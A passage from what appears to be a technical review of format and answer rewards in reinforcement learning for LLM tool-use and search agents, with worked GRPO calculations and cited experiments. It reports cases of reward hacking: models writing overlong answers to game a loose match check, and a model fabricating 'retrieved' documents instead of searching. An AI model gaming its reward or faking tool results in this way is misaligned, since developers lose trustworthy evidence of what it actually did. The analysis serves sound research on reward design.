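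The calculation doesn't explain the decline of Qwen-2.5-7B, because training should be able to improve the accuracy of a model that already nearly always complies with the format. One possible explanation is that long responses are more likely to hit the length limit before the boxed answer. Suppose four of eight attempts are right, three are wrong but boxed, and one is cut off. The advantages are about +0.90 for each right answer, −0.54 for each wrong one and −1.98 for the cut-off attempt. If cut-off attempts tend to contain the most reasoning, the penalty would push the model towards shorter reasoning. Zeng and colleagues didn't test this.

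The penalty is also much harsher than most format bonuses. The table below shows the advantages for another group of eight attempts, with two right answers outside a box, one wrong answer inside a box and five wrong answers outside. A "lenient" program can find the answer wherever it is. The bonus in the last row uses the formula from the follow-up to Search-R1, with a format weight of 0.2.

| Reward | Two right, unboxed | One wrong, boxed | Five wrong, unboxed |
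|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only, lenient program | +1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 |
| Answer only, program reads boxed answers only | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 for any unboxed answer | −0.38 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| Format bonus of 0.2, lenient program | +1.70 | −0.07 | −0.67 |

With the penalty, training suppresses the two right answers and strongly reinforces the boxed wrong one. This is what Zeng and colleagues mean when they object that a format rule penalises correct exploration. The right answers get almost the same advantage with the small bonus as with no format reward. The experiment is therefore good evidence against a penalty of −1, particularly for models that struggle with the format, but weak evidence against a modest bonus.

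The second row is a problem for the answer-only view. A program that reads only boxed answers gives these right answers the same zero as the wrong ones, so the model learns nothing from the group. Hu and colleagues' reward also gives zero to a correct answer outside the answer tags. The lenient program avoids this problem in the example, and a developer can use one with or without a format reward. This is compatible with the advice Zeng and colleagues draw from their experiment, which is to keep responses verifiable and otherwise leave the model room to explore.

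Some developers of search agents still use the harsh version. *DeepResearcher* gives −1 for any format error. *Efficient Agentic Reinforcement Learning with On-Policy Intrinsic Knowledge Boundary Enhancement* (2026) scores well-formed trajectories by exact match, but gives −1 if the thinking tags, the answer tags or a box around the answer are missing, even if the answer is right. The stated purpose of this penalty is to let the program reliably read tool calls and answers.

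### From mathematics to tool calls

Open-Reasoner-Zero and SimpleRL-Zoo leave a gap in the evidence because both study reasoning without tools, mostly in mathematics, where the program reads the output once, after the model has finished. If the model omits the box around its answer, a more lenient program can often still find the answer. A search agent's program has to find the query while the attempt is under way. If it can't, the model gets no passages, and grading the final answer more leniently can't supply them.

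An agent also has to get the format right several times. If a model writes each tagged block correctly 90% of the time, independently of the others, it gets through three searches and an answer without an error only about 66% of the time. Search-R1's retry message makes such errors less harmful.

Hu and colleagues, Jin and colleagues, and Zhang and colleagues all wrote the required tags into their prompts, so their models either learned to follow an instruction about tags more reliably or could already do so. None of these experiments shows a model discovering a tool syntax that nobody had described to it. The answer reward would be a poor way to teach such a syntax, because it can only reinforce calls that the model already makes occasionally.

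*Agent World Model* (2026), which trains agents in synthetic environments with up to 20 turns per attempt, provides a direct counterexample. Without a reward for correct format at each step, the format error rate was still above 20% after 50 training steps, and task completion levelled off below 40%. With the reward, the error rate quickly fell to a low level. *SSRL* (2025), in which a model answers its own search queries from memory, also reports better results with a format reward on every benchmark, for both base and instruct models. These results don't overturn Search-R1's, which came from a simpler format with only two kinds of tag for the program to read, but they mean a developer can't assume that a model will learn the format without a reward for it.

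Another option is to teach the format before reinforcement learning begins. *Open Data Synthesis For Deep Research* (2025) describes a search agent that first learned from worked examples. Its designers then considered it enough to give a reward of 1 if the format and the answer were both correct, and 0 otherwise. This reward has no separate term for format, but a correct answer in the wrong format still scores 0. Starting with worked examples can also limit later gains. When Zeng and colleagues trained Mistral-Small-24B on short solutions to mathematics problems before reinforcement learning, it started out more accurate but reached a lower maximum accuracy, and the effect was stronger after 500 steps of this initial training than after 100.

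### Whether a short reward leaves no room for hacking

Hu and colleagues overstate the case when they write that a minimal design "leaves no room for potential reward hacking". Leaving out the format bonus does remove one way to score without solving the problem, as does leaving out any other term that rewards the model regardless of its answer. But the remaining term can still be exploited, because it measures agreement with a stored answer, and a model can reach agreement in ways the developer didn't intend.

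*ZeroSearch* rewarded only the answer, using exact match in preliminary experiments. The model learned to write excessively long answers, which were more likely to include the correct one. This is a little puzzling, because strict exact match gives 0 to an answer with extra words. Long answers would increase the reward only if the program accepted any answer that contained the stored text, so the implementation was presumably looser than the name suggests. If so, the loophole was in how the program compared the two strings, and leaving out a format reward did not close it.

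The fix was to switch to an F1 reward. If the stored answer is "McComb, Mississippi" and the model writes twenty different words that include both of these, recall is 1 but precision is only 0.1, so the F1 score is about 0.18. The F1 formula is longer than a check for matching text but was harder to exploit in this case, so the length of a reward function is a poor guide to its safety. A developer has to check whether the model can raise its score without doing the task better, given the particular program and questions.

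The choice of questions helped the answer-match reward work in Open-Reasoner-Zero. Hu and colleagues excluded multiple-choice problems and proofs because their rule-based program would have had trouble evaluating them. Multiple-choice problems are also the easiest to guess correctly, and Soubki and colleagues' model learned to copy suggested answers on such problems.

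## The case for rewarding format explicitly

A malformed query never reaches the search engine, which is why Jin and colleagues tried adding a format reward to Search-R1. The argument for such a reward is that making valid calls is part of the task, and a developer who can check the calls directly shouldn't wait for the model to learn to make them from its occasional correct answers.

The first correct answer can take a long time to appear when a question needs several calls. Suppose a model writes each search call correctly half the time, a question needs three calls, and the model answers correctly 30% of the time when all three work. Without retries, about 4% of attempts succeed, and only 17% of groups of five contain a success. If the program also rewards well-formed attempts, about 49% of groups contain both well-formed and malformed ones, so GRPO has a difference in reward to learn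 from. The format reward helps less as the model improves. Once the model writes 95% of its calls correctly, 77% of groups contain a success even without it.

If this argument is right, a format reward should help most with models that start out following the format poorly and with questions that need more than one search.

### Twelve comparisons on search agents

Jin and colleagues ran the most direct test in May 2025. They trained base and instruct versions of Qwen2.5 with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters, using both PPO and GRPO. They trained each combination both with exact match as the only reward and with the format reward added. The training questions were the same as Search-R1's. The table gives the average exact match on seven question-answering datasets.

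| Size and algorithm | Base, answer only | Base, with format | Change | Instruct, answer only | Instruct, with format | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, PPO | 0.303 | 0.389 | +0.086 | 0.325 | 0.334 | +0.009 |
| 3B, GRPO | 0.312 | 0.382 | +0.070 | 0.336 | 0.319 | −0.017 |
| 7B, PPO | 0.431 | 0.434 | +0.003 | 0.385 | 0.370 | −0.015 |
| 7B, GRPO | 0.350 | 0.420 | +0.070 | 0.396 | 0.378 | −0.018 |
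| 14B, PPO | 0.479 | 0.459 | −0.020 | 0.433 | 0.456 | +0.023 |
| 14B, GRPO | 0.462 | 0.491 | +0.029 | 0.446 | 0.471 | +0.025 |

Jin and colleagues write that the format reward "consistently improves final model performance", particularly for base models. Base models did gain more, with a mean change of about +4.0 points compared with +0.1 for instruct models, but "consistently" is too strong because four of the twelve averages fell. The base-model figure comes mostly from three gains of 7 to 9 points. The other nine changes lie between −2.0 and +2.9 points, with no obvious pattern. At 14 billion parameters, for instance, the reward helped the instruct model under PPO and hurt the base model, the reverse of what the argument predicts.

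The scores on individual question sets support the argument better than the averages do. With PPO, the 3-billion-parameter base model gained only about 2 points on each of the three sets that mostly need a single fact, but between 9 and 24 points on the four sets of multi-step questions. Its score rose from 0.049 to 0.150 on Musique and from 0.088 to 0.323 on Bamboogle, the two sets on which Search-R1's smallest base model had barely beaten plain retrieval. Bad formatting was therefore probably holding that model back. GRPO produced the same pattern at this size.

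By contrast, the 7-billion-parameter base model trained with GRPO improved by 5 to 11 points on every set, including the single-fact ones. Its answer-only score was unusually low, at 0.350 compared with 0.431 for the same model trained with PPO. Jin and colleagues trained for up to 600 steps and, if a run collapsed, reported the last checkpoint before the collapse. The format reward may therefore have helped this model mainly by keeping training stable for longer, though they don't report when each run collapsed.

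Two features of the experiment probably favour the format reward. Jin and colleagues tried four values of the format weight $\lambda$ for each model size and kept the best, whereas the answer-only reward had only one chance to do well. The answer-only averages for PPO at 3 and 7 billion parameters are also identical to those in Search-R1, which suggests that Jin and colleagues reused the earlier runs. If so, any other difference between the two sets of runs would also affect the comparison. Neither feature could plausibly explain a jump from 0.088 to 0.323, but a change of 2 points in either direction could easily be noise.

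The results don't prove that a format reward gets a model to use its tools, since the checking code also passes attempts with no search. Jin and colleagues also trained DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, the one that had trouble starting searches. They apparently included the format reward, since they compare the results with the Qwen2.5 scores from the "with format" columns above. The reasoning model scored only 0.344 with PPO, and with GRPO its training collapsed and it scored 0.100.

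### Why too much weight on format hurts

Jin and colleagues also varied $\lambda$ for the 7-billion-parameter base model trained with PPO. A small weight had little effect. Larger weights made the training reward converge faster, but a weight that was too large lowered the final benchmark score, which they attribute to overfitting to the format reward.

The plotted reward includes the format points, which makes the faster convergence less impressive than it sounds. A model with perfect formatting and 40% accuracy receives an average reward of 0.52 when $\lambda$ is 0.2, and 0.88 when $\lambda$ is 0.8. The curve for $\lambda = 0.8$ rises higher and sooner even though accuracy is the same.

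To see how a large weight could do damage, consider a model that might make one more search before answering. Let $g$ be the increase in its chance of a correct answer, and $b$ the increase in its chance of breaking the format somewhere. The extra search changes the expected reward by

$$\Delta E[r] = (1-\lambda)\,g - \lambda\,b$$

Suppose searching adds 10 percentage points to the chance of a correct answer and 5 points to the chance of a formatting error. With $\lambda = 0.2$ the expected reward rises by 0.07, so training favours searching. With $\lambda = 0.6$ it rises by only 0.01, and with $\lambda = 0.8$ it falls by 0.02. At that weight the model gets a higher expected reward by answering straight away, because it has fewer tags to get wrong. Jin and colleagues didn't test whether their models searched less at high weights, so this is only a possible explanation.

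By the same formula, the problem should fade as the model's formatting improves. Once an extra search carries almost no risk of an error, $b$ is close to zero and even a large $\lambda$ no longer makes searching lower the expected reward. However, the model may stop searching before its formatting becomes that reliable.

The format reward helped least in this setting, where the best weight raised the average from 0.431 to 0.434. The study shows that a bad weight can do harm, but a developer training a weaker model would have to search for the right weight again.

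### Agents with stricter tool formats

The case for a format reward is stronger when tool calls are harder to write than those of a search agent, which has only one tool and two kinds of tag that matter. In the Agent World Model experiment, reported in *Infinity Synthetic Environments for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) found that format errors persisted without such a reward. They generated 1,000 simulated applications, such as shops and booking systems, each with its own database and an average of 35 tools. They then used GRPO to train Qwen3 models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters on about half of these applications. Because there was no stored answer to match, GPT-5 judged each finished attempt with the help of code that compared the database before and after. It gave 1 for a completed task, 0.1 for a partly completed one and 0 otherwise.

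A program checked the format at every turn. It required some reasoning between thinking tags, the name of an existing tool, and arguments that fitted the tool's specification. The agent also had to request the list of tools exactly once, as its first call. If it continued past a single turn, it had to make at least one successful call after that request. Breaking any of these rules ended the attempt with a reward of −1.

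Format errors stayed above 20% without a format reward. Adding one reduced them and cut the average time per attempt by about 27%, presumably in part because the program no longer had to run broken attempts to the end.

The persistent errors are good evidence that the outcome reward can be too slow at teaching a complicated format, even to models that could already call tools. But Wang and colleagues report a single rate for all their rules, so the 20% doesn't mean that one call in five failed to reach a tool. Some violations, such as asking for the list of tools twice, needn't stop the agent from finishing the task. An outcome reward does little to discourage these harmless violations, so they may make up some of the 20%.

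The penalty of −1 worked here, although the same penalty damaged the mathematics models in SimpleRL-Zoo. This is probably because an unboxed answer can still be right, whereas a call to a nonexistent tool achieves nothing, so penalising such calls rarely discourages useful behaviour.

One of the rules did seem to have a drawback. It gives −1 to an agent that makes no successful call after listing the tools, even if the agent saw that none was suitable and told the user so. On BFCLv3, a benchmark of function calling, training raised the 8-billion-parameter model's overall score from 53.8 to 65.9 but lowered its score on hallucination tests from 76.4 to 70.8. Wang and colleagues think the format reward is a likely cause, because it always encourages tool use and penalises refusals. Their training tasks also contained no cases where refusing was correct, which could have had the same effect.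 The 4-billion-parameter model barely changed on these tests, and the 14-billion-parameter model improved slightly.

In *Atlas*, Wu, Zhai and colleagues (2026) removed the format reward from an agent whose call syntax was even less familiar. They used PPO to train Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct to pass each problem to a suitable combination of another model and a tool, such as a coding model with a Python interpreter. A valid call had to give the model's name, an "at" sign, the tool's name, a colon and the input, and both names had to exist. The full reward gave 1 for a correct answer and −1 for any format error, with a small penalty for choosing a worse model than necessary.

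Removing the format reward lowered average accuracy on ten benchmarks from 59.4% to 53.3%, and accuracy fell on all ten. The largest drops were on mathematics competitions with only 30 or 40 problems, where a 10-point drop can mean only three more wrong answers, but the agent also lost 6.4 points on a set of 974 programming tasks and 4.5 on 1,572 logic questions. Wu and colleagues attribute the loss to malformed tool calls that spoiled the rest of the attempt, though they don't report how many there were.

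Before training, the same model had averaged 36.4%. It therefore made nearly three quarters of its total improvement without any format reward, though adding one still helped a good deal. This was an instruct model, so the result also complicates the finding that instruct models gain almost nothing from a format reward. The benefit probably depends on how well a model already knows the particular syntax, and general instruction-following is only a rough guide to that.

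A similar ablation suggests that worked examples don't always remove the need for a format reward. In *RecThinker*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained the reasoning model QwQ-32B to recommend products and films. The model could look up a user's history or an item's details before ranking ten candidates. They first trained it on examples of successful, well-formed attempts, then used reinforcement learning. The reward was −1 if the output had any format error. Otherwise, it was a ranking score, which is 1 if the right item comes first and falls as the item moves down the list, plus a small bonus for using a sensible number of tools.

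Averaged over four test sets, the full method scored 0.634. Without the format term it scored 0.599, lower than the 0.612 the model had reached before reinforcement learning, so training without that term made the agent worse. The direction was the same on all four sets, but I wouldn't put much weight on the exact differences, because each set had only 100 users and removing the ranking score gave almost the same result (0.598).

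### Rewarding the contents of a call

In *ToolRL*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2025) argue that answer matching is too coarse a signal for tool use, because an agent may call several tools with many different parameters. They reward the contents of a call as well as its structure, since a well-formed call can still be the wrong one.

*ToolSample* (2025) describes a reward of this kind. One part gives 1 if the response contains the required elements in the right order and 0 otherwise. The other parts compare the tool names, parameter names and values in the model's calls with those in stored reference calls. Suppose the reference call converts 50 euros to dollars, and the model picks the right tool but enters pounds as the target currency. The model gets credit for the format, the tool, all three parameter names and two of the three values. A reward that requires the whole call to match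 would give it no credit for the call's contents, the same as if it had picked the wrong tool.

Qian and colleagues compared their detailed reward with coarser versions, including one that required an exact match for the entire set of calls. Their conference slides, *Reward Is All Tool Learning Needs*, report that the coarser rewards slowed learning and lowered final performance. They also found that shifting the reward weights smoothly from format to correctness during training worked better than keeping them fixed or switching suddenly. This fits Jin and colleagues' finding that a large format weight speeds up early learning but becomes harmful if it stays in place.

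Qian and colleagues report a 17% improvement over the untrained models and 15% over models trained on worked examples. These figures are for the whole design, so we can't tell from them how much the format reward contributed. Other researchers have kept the reward simple. *MATCH* (2026), which reviews recent designs, contrasts ToolRL's separate scores with Tool-N1, which gives a single pass or fail.

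ToolRL's approach also needs a reference call for each step. That is reasonable for a currency converter, where there is usually one right call. It works much less well for a search engine, because dozens of queries might find the same passage, and a reward for matching one of them would penalise the rest. Jin and colleagues avoided this by checking only the tags, and found that adding a reward for retrieving the right passages did not help.

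### When models exploit the format reward

Critics object that a model can earn the format reward without doing the task. This can happen in two ways, which need different remedies. The format check may be badly specified, so that useless output passes it. Or the check may be sound but weighted so heavily that the model learns to keep its formatting correct even when this makes its answers worse.

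Tang, Cao and colleagues give a clear example of a badly specified format reward in *Ring-Zero* (July 2026). They trained a 104-billion-parameter base model on mathematics, without tools, and gave it one point for a correct answer and one for format. A loose version of the format rule required only the thinking tags. Under this rule, the responses grew rapidly longer while the reward stayed flat. When they read the output, they found that the model was adding garbled text after its answer and never stopping.

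The stricter version gave credit only to attempts that contained a thinking block and an answer block, both properly closed, followed by the marker that ends the output. This stopped the runaway growth, and Tang and colleagues used the strict rule in all their later training, including that of a trillion-parameter model.

The garbled text isn't a typical case of reward hacking, because the reward didn't rise, although Tang and colleagues describe it as exploitation of the loose format. The loose rule only failed to discourage the extra text. Something else must have encouraged it, and a good candidate is their loss calculation at this stage, which gave longer responses more influence to promote long reasoning. A developer who watched only the reward would have seen a stalled run and might have blamed the mathematics.

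Reducing the weight of the format reward would not have fixed this, because the garbled text affected neither the score from the loose format rule nor the answer reward. Likewise, a smaller penalty for refusals in Agent World Model would discourage honest refusals less, but it would be better to change the rule so that an agent can decline when no tool fits.

The decline at high values of $\lambda$ happened because formatting counted for more than a correct answer. The formatting that Jin and colleagues rewarded was mostly what they wanted, and a stricter check would have made the decline worse by giving the model more ways to lose a reward that already had too much weight.

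A developer can usually tell the two apart by reading some of the attempts that earned full format points. If they contain garbage, empty blocks or calls that do nothing, the check needs to be tighter. If they look fine but accuracy or the number of searches is falling, the weight is probably too high.

A precise check with a modest weight answers much of the objection, but it still gives points to wrong answers. When every answer in a group is wrong, lowering the weight doesn't help, because GRPO rescales the rewards within each group. On the hardest questions, the model may therefore learn only to format its wrong answers correctly. Early in training that can be useful, because the model needs working calls before it can find any answers. Later, a format error in one failed attempt can still produce a full-sized update that has nothing to do with solving the question.

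## Ways to keep format in order without an unconditional format reward

Some developers want well-formed tool calls but don't think format should be rewarded when the answer is wrong. They can keep the plain answer reward and select more carefully which attempts the model learns from. They can also reward format only when the answer is right, or teach it in a separate stage before they start rewarding answers.

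### Filtering the successful attempts

*rStar2-Agent* (Shang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter model to solve mathematics problems with a Python interpreter. The reward was 1 or 0 based only on the final answer, so an attempt could earn a 1 despite failed tool calls. In attempts that earned a 1 under ordinary GRPO, the share of calls that failed fell at first, then levelled off at around 15% for Qwen2.5-32B and 10% for Qwen3-14B. These failures include code that crashed as well as calls that the program couldn't parse.

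The obvious fix is to deduct points for failed calls. Shang and colleagues rejected it because it needs careful tuning, invites reward hacking and may discourage exploration early in training. They left the reward alone and changed which attempts enter the update:

1. The model makes 32 attempts at each problem, twice as many as the update will use.
2. The program scores each attempt 1 or 0 on its final answer.
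3. It keeps half of the failures, chosen at random.
4. It gives each success a penalty for tool errors and untidy tags, then keeps half of the successes, favouring those with low penalties.
5. It computes GRPO advantages for the 16 remaining attempts from their 0-or-1 rewards. The penalties play no part in this step.

The penalty has two parts. The first is the share of tool calls that failed:

$$p_{\text{err}} = \begin{cases} 0.5 & \text{if the attempt made no calls} \\ \dfrac{\text{failed calls}}{\text{all calls}} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

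The second concerns the answer tags, because models in long attempts often kept writing after they had answered:

$$p_{\text{format}} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if there are no answer tags} \\ \min\left(1, \dfrac{\text{answer tags} - 1}{\text{turns}}\right) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The chance of keeping a success is inversely proportional to the sum of the two.

Suppose 12 of the 32 attempts are right. The program keeps 10 of the 20 failures and 6 of the 12 successes. One success took five turns, made four calls of which one failed, and answered once, so its penalty is 0.25. Another also took five turns and made four calls, but two failed and it answered twice. Its penalty is 0.5 + 1/5 = 0.7, which makes the first attempt 2.8 times as likely as the second to be the one picked in any single draw. (A flawless attempt has a penalty of zero and would get infinite weight, so a working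 program needs a small constant or something similar.)

The filtered group contains 6 successes out of 16, the same proportion as before, so each success still gets an advantage of about +1.29 and each failure about −0.77. A messy success has no effect on the model if the program drops it, and gets the full +1.29 if the program keeps it. The filter therefore never trains the model away from a right answer for being messy, whereas a penalty in the reward can. A wrong answer also gains nothing from good formatting, since the program ignores format when it picks the failures.

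The reward depends only on the answer, but training still favours clean format because messy successes enter the update less often, which on average works like giving them a smaller advantage. When scoring messiness, Shang and colleagues gave attempts without tool calls a penalty of 0.5 to encourage tool use, so a correct solution by pure reasoning gets the same score as one in which half the calls failed. A model could in principle lower its share of failed calls by adding trivial calls that always work. Shang and colleagues don't report this happening, and the model would still need the right answer to benefit.

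Such preferences can reduce accuracy. In one of their failed experiments, the filter disfavoured successes that contained repeated phrases, and the model became less accurate. Some of the repetition came from the model running similar code on different inputs to check its result.

With the standard filter, tool errors in the successful attempts kept falling instead of levelling off. Over 300 training steps, accuracy on AIME 2024 and 2025 stayed above that of unfiltered GRPO, and responses were shorter. Shang and colleagues plot the fall in errors but do not give a final rate.

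The comparison slightly favours the filter, because the filtered run made 32 attempts per problem and the unfiltered run made only 16. On a problem that the model solves 2% of the time, 32 attempts include at least one success about 48% of the time, compared with 28% for 16 attempts. The filter always keeps a success if there is only one, so the filtered run had more usable groups on hard problems, regardless of the filter's effect on format. A fairer test would have given plain GRPO 32 attempts too. Shang and colleagues also didn't run a version with a penalty for tool errors, so their case against penalties rests on argument rather than a direct test.

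The filter also has no effect on a problem where every attempt succeeds, because the advantages are then all zero. This was true of over 70% of the problems in a batch by the end of the second of three training stages. The third stage used harder problems, on which the filter could act again.

### Paying for format only when the answer is right

A developer can also reward correct format only when the answer is right, which is known as gating. Lin, Liang and colleagues (2026) used gating in *QuarkMedSearch* to train a Chinese-language medical search agent with 30 billion parameters. A right answer earns 1.0 if the format is correct and 0.8 if it isn't. A wrong answer earns 0 regardless of format.

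They compared this with a reward that added a format score to the correctness score. With that reward, the format score rose steadily while correctness fluctuated without a clear trend. The model had learned to force out an answer, right or wrong, before its context ran out, because a finished attempt earned the format score. With the gate, correctness rose steadily and format improved too.

Lin and colleagues report that the problem appeared even when format was only a small part of the total reward. This fits how GRPO enlarges even a tiny format bonus when every answer in a group is wrong. Here the bonus would favour attempts that gave a wrong answer over those that ran out of context, whereas the gate gives both the same reward. Such groups are probably common in this kind of training, since an existing search agent needed about 27 tool calls on average for a sample of Lin and colleagues'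 questions, even counting only those it could sometimes answer.

This is good evidence that an added bonus can go wrong, but it comes from training curves, and Lin and colleagues give no benchmark scores for the added version. Their setting also suited the gate, because they had already fine-tuned the model on worked examples and it had little left to learn from a format bonus. The small base models that gained most from Jin and colleagues' added bonus had no such fine-tuning and needed only a few searches per question. Both results can be right if an added bonus helps while a model is learning the format and does harm afterwards.

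A gate can't help a model that never gets an answer right. It limits the pressure on format to questions the model can already solve. On those questions, the same scaling can make the pressure stronger than the 0.2 deduction suggests. If all eight attempts are right and one is malformed, the malformed attempt gets −2.65 and the others get +0.38. This suppresses a right answer, but only in favour of other right answers to the same question.

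Gates have also helped with rewards other than format rewards. *OpenReward* (2025) trains a model that uses tools to judge long answers, and rewards tool use only when the final judgement is correct. The model searched too much when tool use was rewarded without this gate, and too little when only the judgement was rewarded. *H²R* (2026) tested a gate on a process reward for mathematics, using Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Accuracy was 45.7% with a strict gate, which let only correct solutions earn the process reward, 41.3% with a softer gate and 39.1% with no gate. Wrong solutions with high process scores made up 34.2% of wrong responses without a gate and 0% with the strict gate. The accuracy figures are more informative, because the 0% may hold by construction if the measure counts only solutions that received credit.

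With a reward that gives partial credit, a gate can leak. *What Broke & Why* recommends this form for a search agent:

$$R = F_1 + F_1 \cdot \sigma(F_1) \cdot B$$

Here $B$ is the sum of the extra rewards, such as those for grounding an answer in evidence and avoiding redundant steps, and $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$. A completely wrong answer has an F1 of 0 and gets none of $B$, while a perfect one gets 73% of it. But if the stored answer is "McComb, Mississippi", the wrong answer "Houston, Mississippi" has an F1 of 0.5 and still gets 31% of $B$, whereas a gate based on exact match would give it nothing.

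### Making the answer conditional on format

Chen, Zong and colleagues (2026) reverse the condition in *A²TGPO*, where they train search agents with Search-R1's retrieval setup. An answer counts only if the output contains thinking tags, answer tags and a box around the final answer. They describe a violation as receiving "no credit", but their formula gives it −1, so a right answer with a missing box scores below a well-formed wrong answer, which gets 0. *Efficient Agentic Reinforcement Learning with On-Policy Intrinsic Knowledge Boundary Enhancement* uses the same rule.

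The next table applies these rules to one group of eight attempts. One is right and well-formed, one is right but malformed, three are wrong but well-formed, and three are wrong and malformed. For the rStar2-Agent filter, these eight are the larger pool from which it keeps four. The A²TGPO row leaves out a separate signal that Chen and colleagues add for each turn.

| Method | Right, well-formed | Right, malformed | Wrong, well-formed | Wrong, malformed |
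|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | +1.73 | +1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 |
| Added format bonus of 0.2 | +1.94 | +1.39 | −0.28 | −0.83 |
| rStar2-Agent filter | +1.73, usually kept | 0, usually dropped | −0.58 if kept | −0.58 if kept |
| QuarkMedSearch gate | +1.97 | +1.46 | −0.57 | −0.57 |
| A²TGPO rule | +1.98 | −0.90 | +0.54 | −0.90 |

The QuarkMedSearch gate still strongly reinforces the malformed right answer in this group and treats all wrong answers alike. The A²TGPO rule suppresses the malformed right answer and reinforces the three well-formed wrong ones. The same reversal made a penalty of −1 so damaging in Zeng and colleagues' mathematics experiments.

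The penalty didn't stop Chen and colleagues' models from learning. Their Qwen2.5-7B model's average exact match on multi-step questions rose from 2.1 before training to 45.8 after. They didn't try a milder rule, so we can't tell from this result whether the penalty helped or hurt. The signal for each turn may have made the penalty less harmful, because that signal rewards searches that make the stored answer more probable to the model, whatever the final format.

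As Chen and colleagues define it, the rule checks only the thinking tags, the answer tags and the box, so an attempt with a broken search call can pass if the model recovers and finishes properly. The rStar2-Agent filter is less strict with correct answers, but it inspects every call, so it does more to discourage faulty calls.

### Teaching the format first

Filtering and gating both depend on correct answers, and a model that can't yet write a working call may produce very few. Shang and colleagues dealt with this by fine-tuning the Qwen3-14B base model before reinforcement learning. They used about 165,000 examples of function calls, 30,000 of instruction-following and 27,000 of chat. They left out worked mathematical reasoning because they wanted to teach the format without training the model into a particular way of solving problems, and to keep its early responses short.

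The fine-tuned model scored 63.1 on BFCLv3, slightly above the official Qwen3-14B's 61.5, but only 3.3% on AIME 2024. Reinforcement learning on mathematics alone then raised the AIME score to 80.6%. The BFCLv3 score fell to 60.8, so the model lost little of its general skill with tools. These results are at least consistent with Zeng and colleagues' finding that fine-tuning on short worked solutions can limit later gains, though Shang and colleagues didn't fine-tune the same model on reasoning examples for comparison.

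*GRADUS* (2026) gives a further reason for starting with examples. They raise the success rate, so fewer groups consist entirely of failures.

Reinforcement learning alone can also teach the format, if the answer doesn't count at first. *R1-Searcher* (Song, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) did this with the Qwen2.5-7B base model and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In the first stage, the reward was 0.5 for making at least one search plus 0.5 for correct format, with nothing for the answer. In the second stage, the reward was the answer's F1 score, minus 2 if the format was wrong.

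The first stage ranks a well-formed wrong answer above a malformed right one. Critics of format rewards object to this ranking, but here it is temporary. Song and colleagues used only 350 questions for the first stage and more than 8,000 for the second. When they left out the first stage, the Llama model stopped searching and answered directly, though they give no figures for this.

Their format rules also addressed a more serious problem than untidy tags. In some attempts, the model wrote the "retrieved" documents itself without sending a query. Such an attempt would still earn the full answer-only reward if its answer matched, so the rules forbade the model from generating documents without searching.

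R1-Searcher's second stage still enforced format, replacing the first stage's bonus for good format with a deduction of 2 for bad format. A malformed right answer therefore earns at most −1, less than the 0 for a well-formed wrong answer. Because of this penalty, the results can't show that the first stage would have been enough to keep format in order.

*Visual Reasoning through Tool-supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests more cleanly whether behaviour learned early in training lasts. It compares training runs that use the same image problems, prompts and accuracy reward. A model trained on accuracy alone stayed near one tool call per problem. A model that first went through a stage with rewards for using tools made around three to five, even though the second stage dropped those rewards. Behaviour can therefore persist after the reward for it is removed. But the comparison counts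 calls, and a model could keep making calls while making more formatting errors in them.

In *RODS*, Fang, Lu and colleagues (2026) used a more detailed format stage for agents that hold long conversations and call many different tools. They first trained on 100 tasks with a reward for format alone. This reward distinguished between turns with broken tags, calls that didn't fit the tool's specification, and valid calls that failed when run. An attempt with no tool call earned nothing. They ended this stage when validation performance changed by less than 1% over a full pass through the data and the size of the updates had settled. After that, the reward was the share of the conversation's turns that the agent completed successfully.

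With the full method, Qwen3-4B-Instruct's score on BFCLv3's multi-turn tasks rose from 22.1% to 56.0%. Fang and colleagues trained the comparison methods in the same three stages, so we can't tell how much the format stage contributed. Their way of deciding when to end that stage is still useful, because a fixed number of steps could be too few for one model and too many for another. But a sharp change of reward may not be ideal, since Qian and colleagues got better results from a gradual shift.

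Most of these developers continued to encourage correct format after the first stage. Shang and colleagues added their filter, Lin and colleagues their gate, and Song and colleagues a penalty. In RODS, a turn counts as complete only if its calls run successfully, so the later reward also discourages broken calls. A stronger KL penalty could also keep the model close to its fine-tuned version. With a plain answer reward and none of these measures, the model retains the format it learned early only if later updates happen not to disturb it.

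## When format survives without a reward, and when it collapses or drifts

Some models trained with an answer-match reward have kept a usable format, while others have lost it completely. *Peak-Then-Collapse and the Four Interface Channels of Knowledge-Graph Tool Use* (Sun and Kazakov, 2026) reports one of the most complete losses, in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct trained with GRPO to answer questions from Freebase, a knowledge graph (a database that stores facts as named relations between entities).

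Two of the model's four commands listed the relations leading out of or into an entity, and the other two listed the entities at the other end of a chosen relation. To find the capital of the state that contains Chicago, the model might follow one relation from Chicago to Illinois and another from Illinois to Springfield. In this version of the task, entities had codes such as m.0d3k14, and a query that found nothing returned an empty list. The model had up to five turns for tool calls.

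Sun and Kazakov first fine-tuned the model on 5,000 worked examples that a program built from the known path to each answer. They then tried several rewards, most of them meant to fix a problem with an earlier one. The table gives exact match on 3,531 test questions.

| Reward | What it scores | Exact match |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | Half exact match, half F1 | 0% |
| Answer only, Search-R1 settings | Exact match | 0% |
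| Step reward | Answer, call syntax, use of a relation on the correct path, and agreement between reasoning and calls | 32.5% at step 500 |
| Command reward | 25% answer, 50% variety of commands, 25% share of calls with non-empty results | 32.2% at step 100, near 0% by step 250 |
| Command reward, KL penalty five times stronger | The same | 38.4% at step 400 |
| Retrieval reward | 25% answer, 50% variety of commands, 25% share of calls whose results appear in the answer | 39.5% at step 250, 0% at step 300 |
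| Command reward after fine-tuning on 14,082 of the model's own successes | The same as the command reward | 40.0% at step 500 |

In both answer-only runs, none of the 3,531 outputs was well-formed. The second run reimplemented Search-R1's recipe, including its weak KL penalty of 0.001.

### Too few successes to learn from

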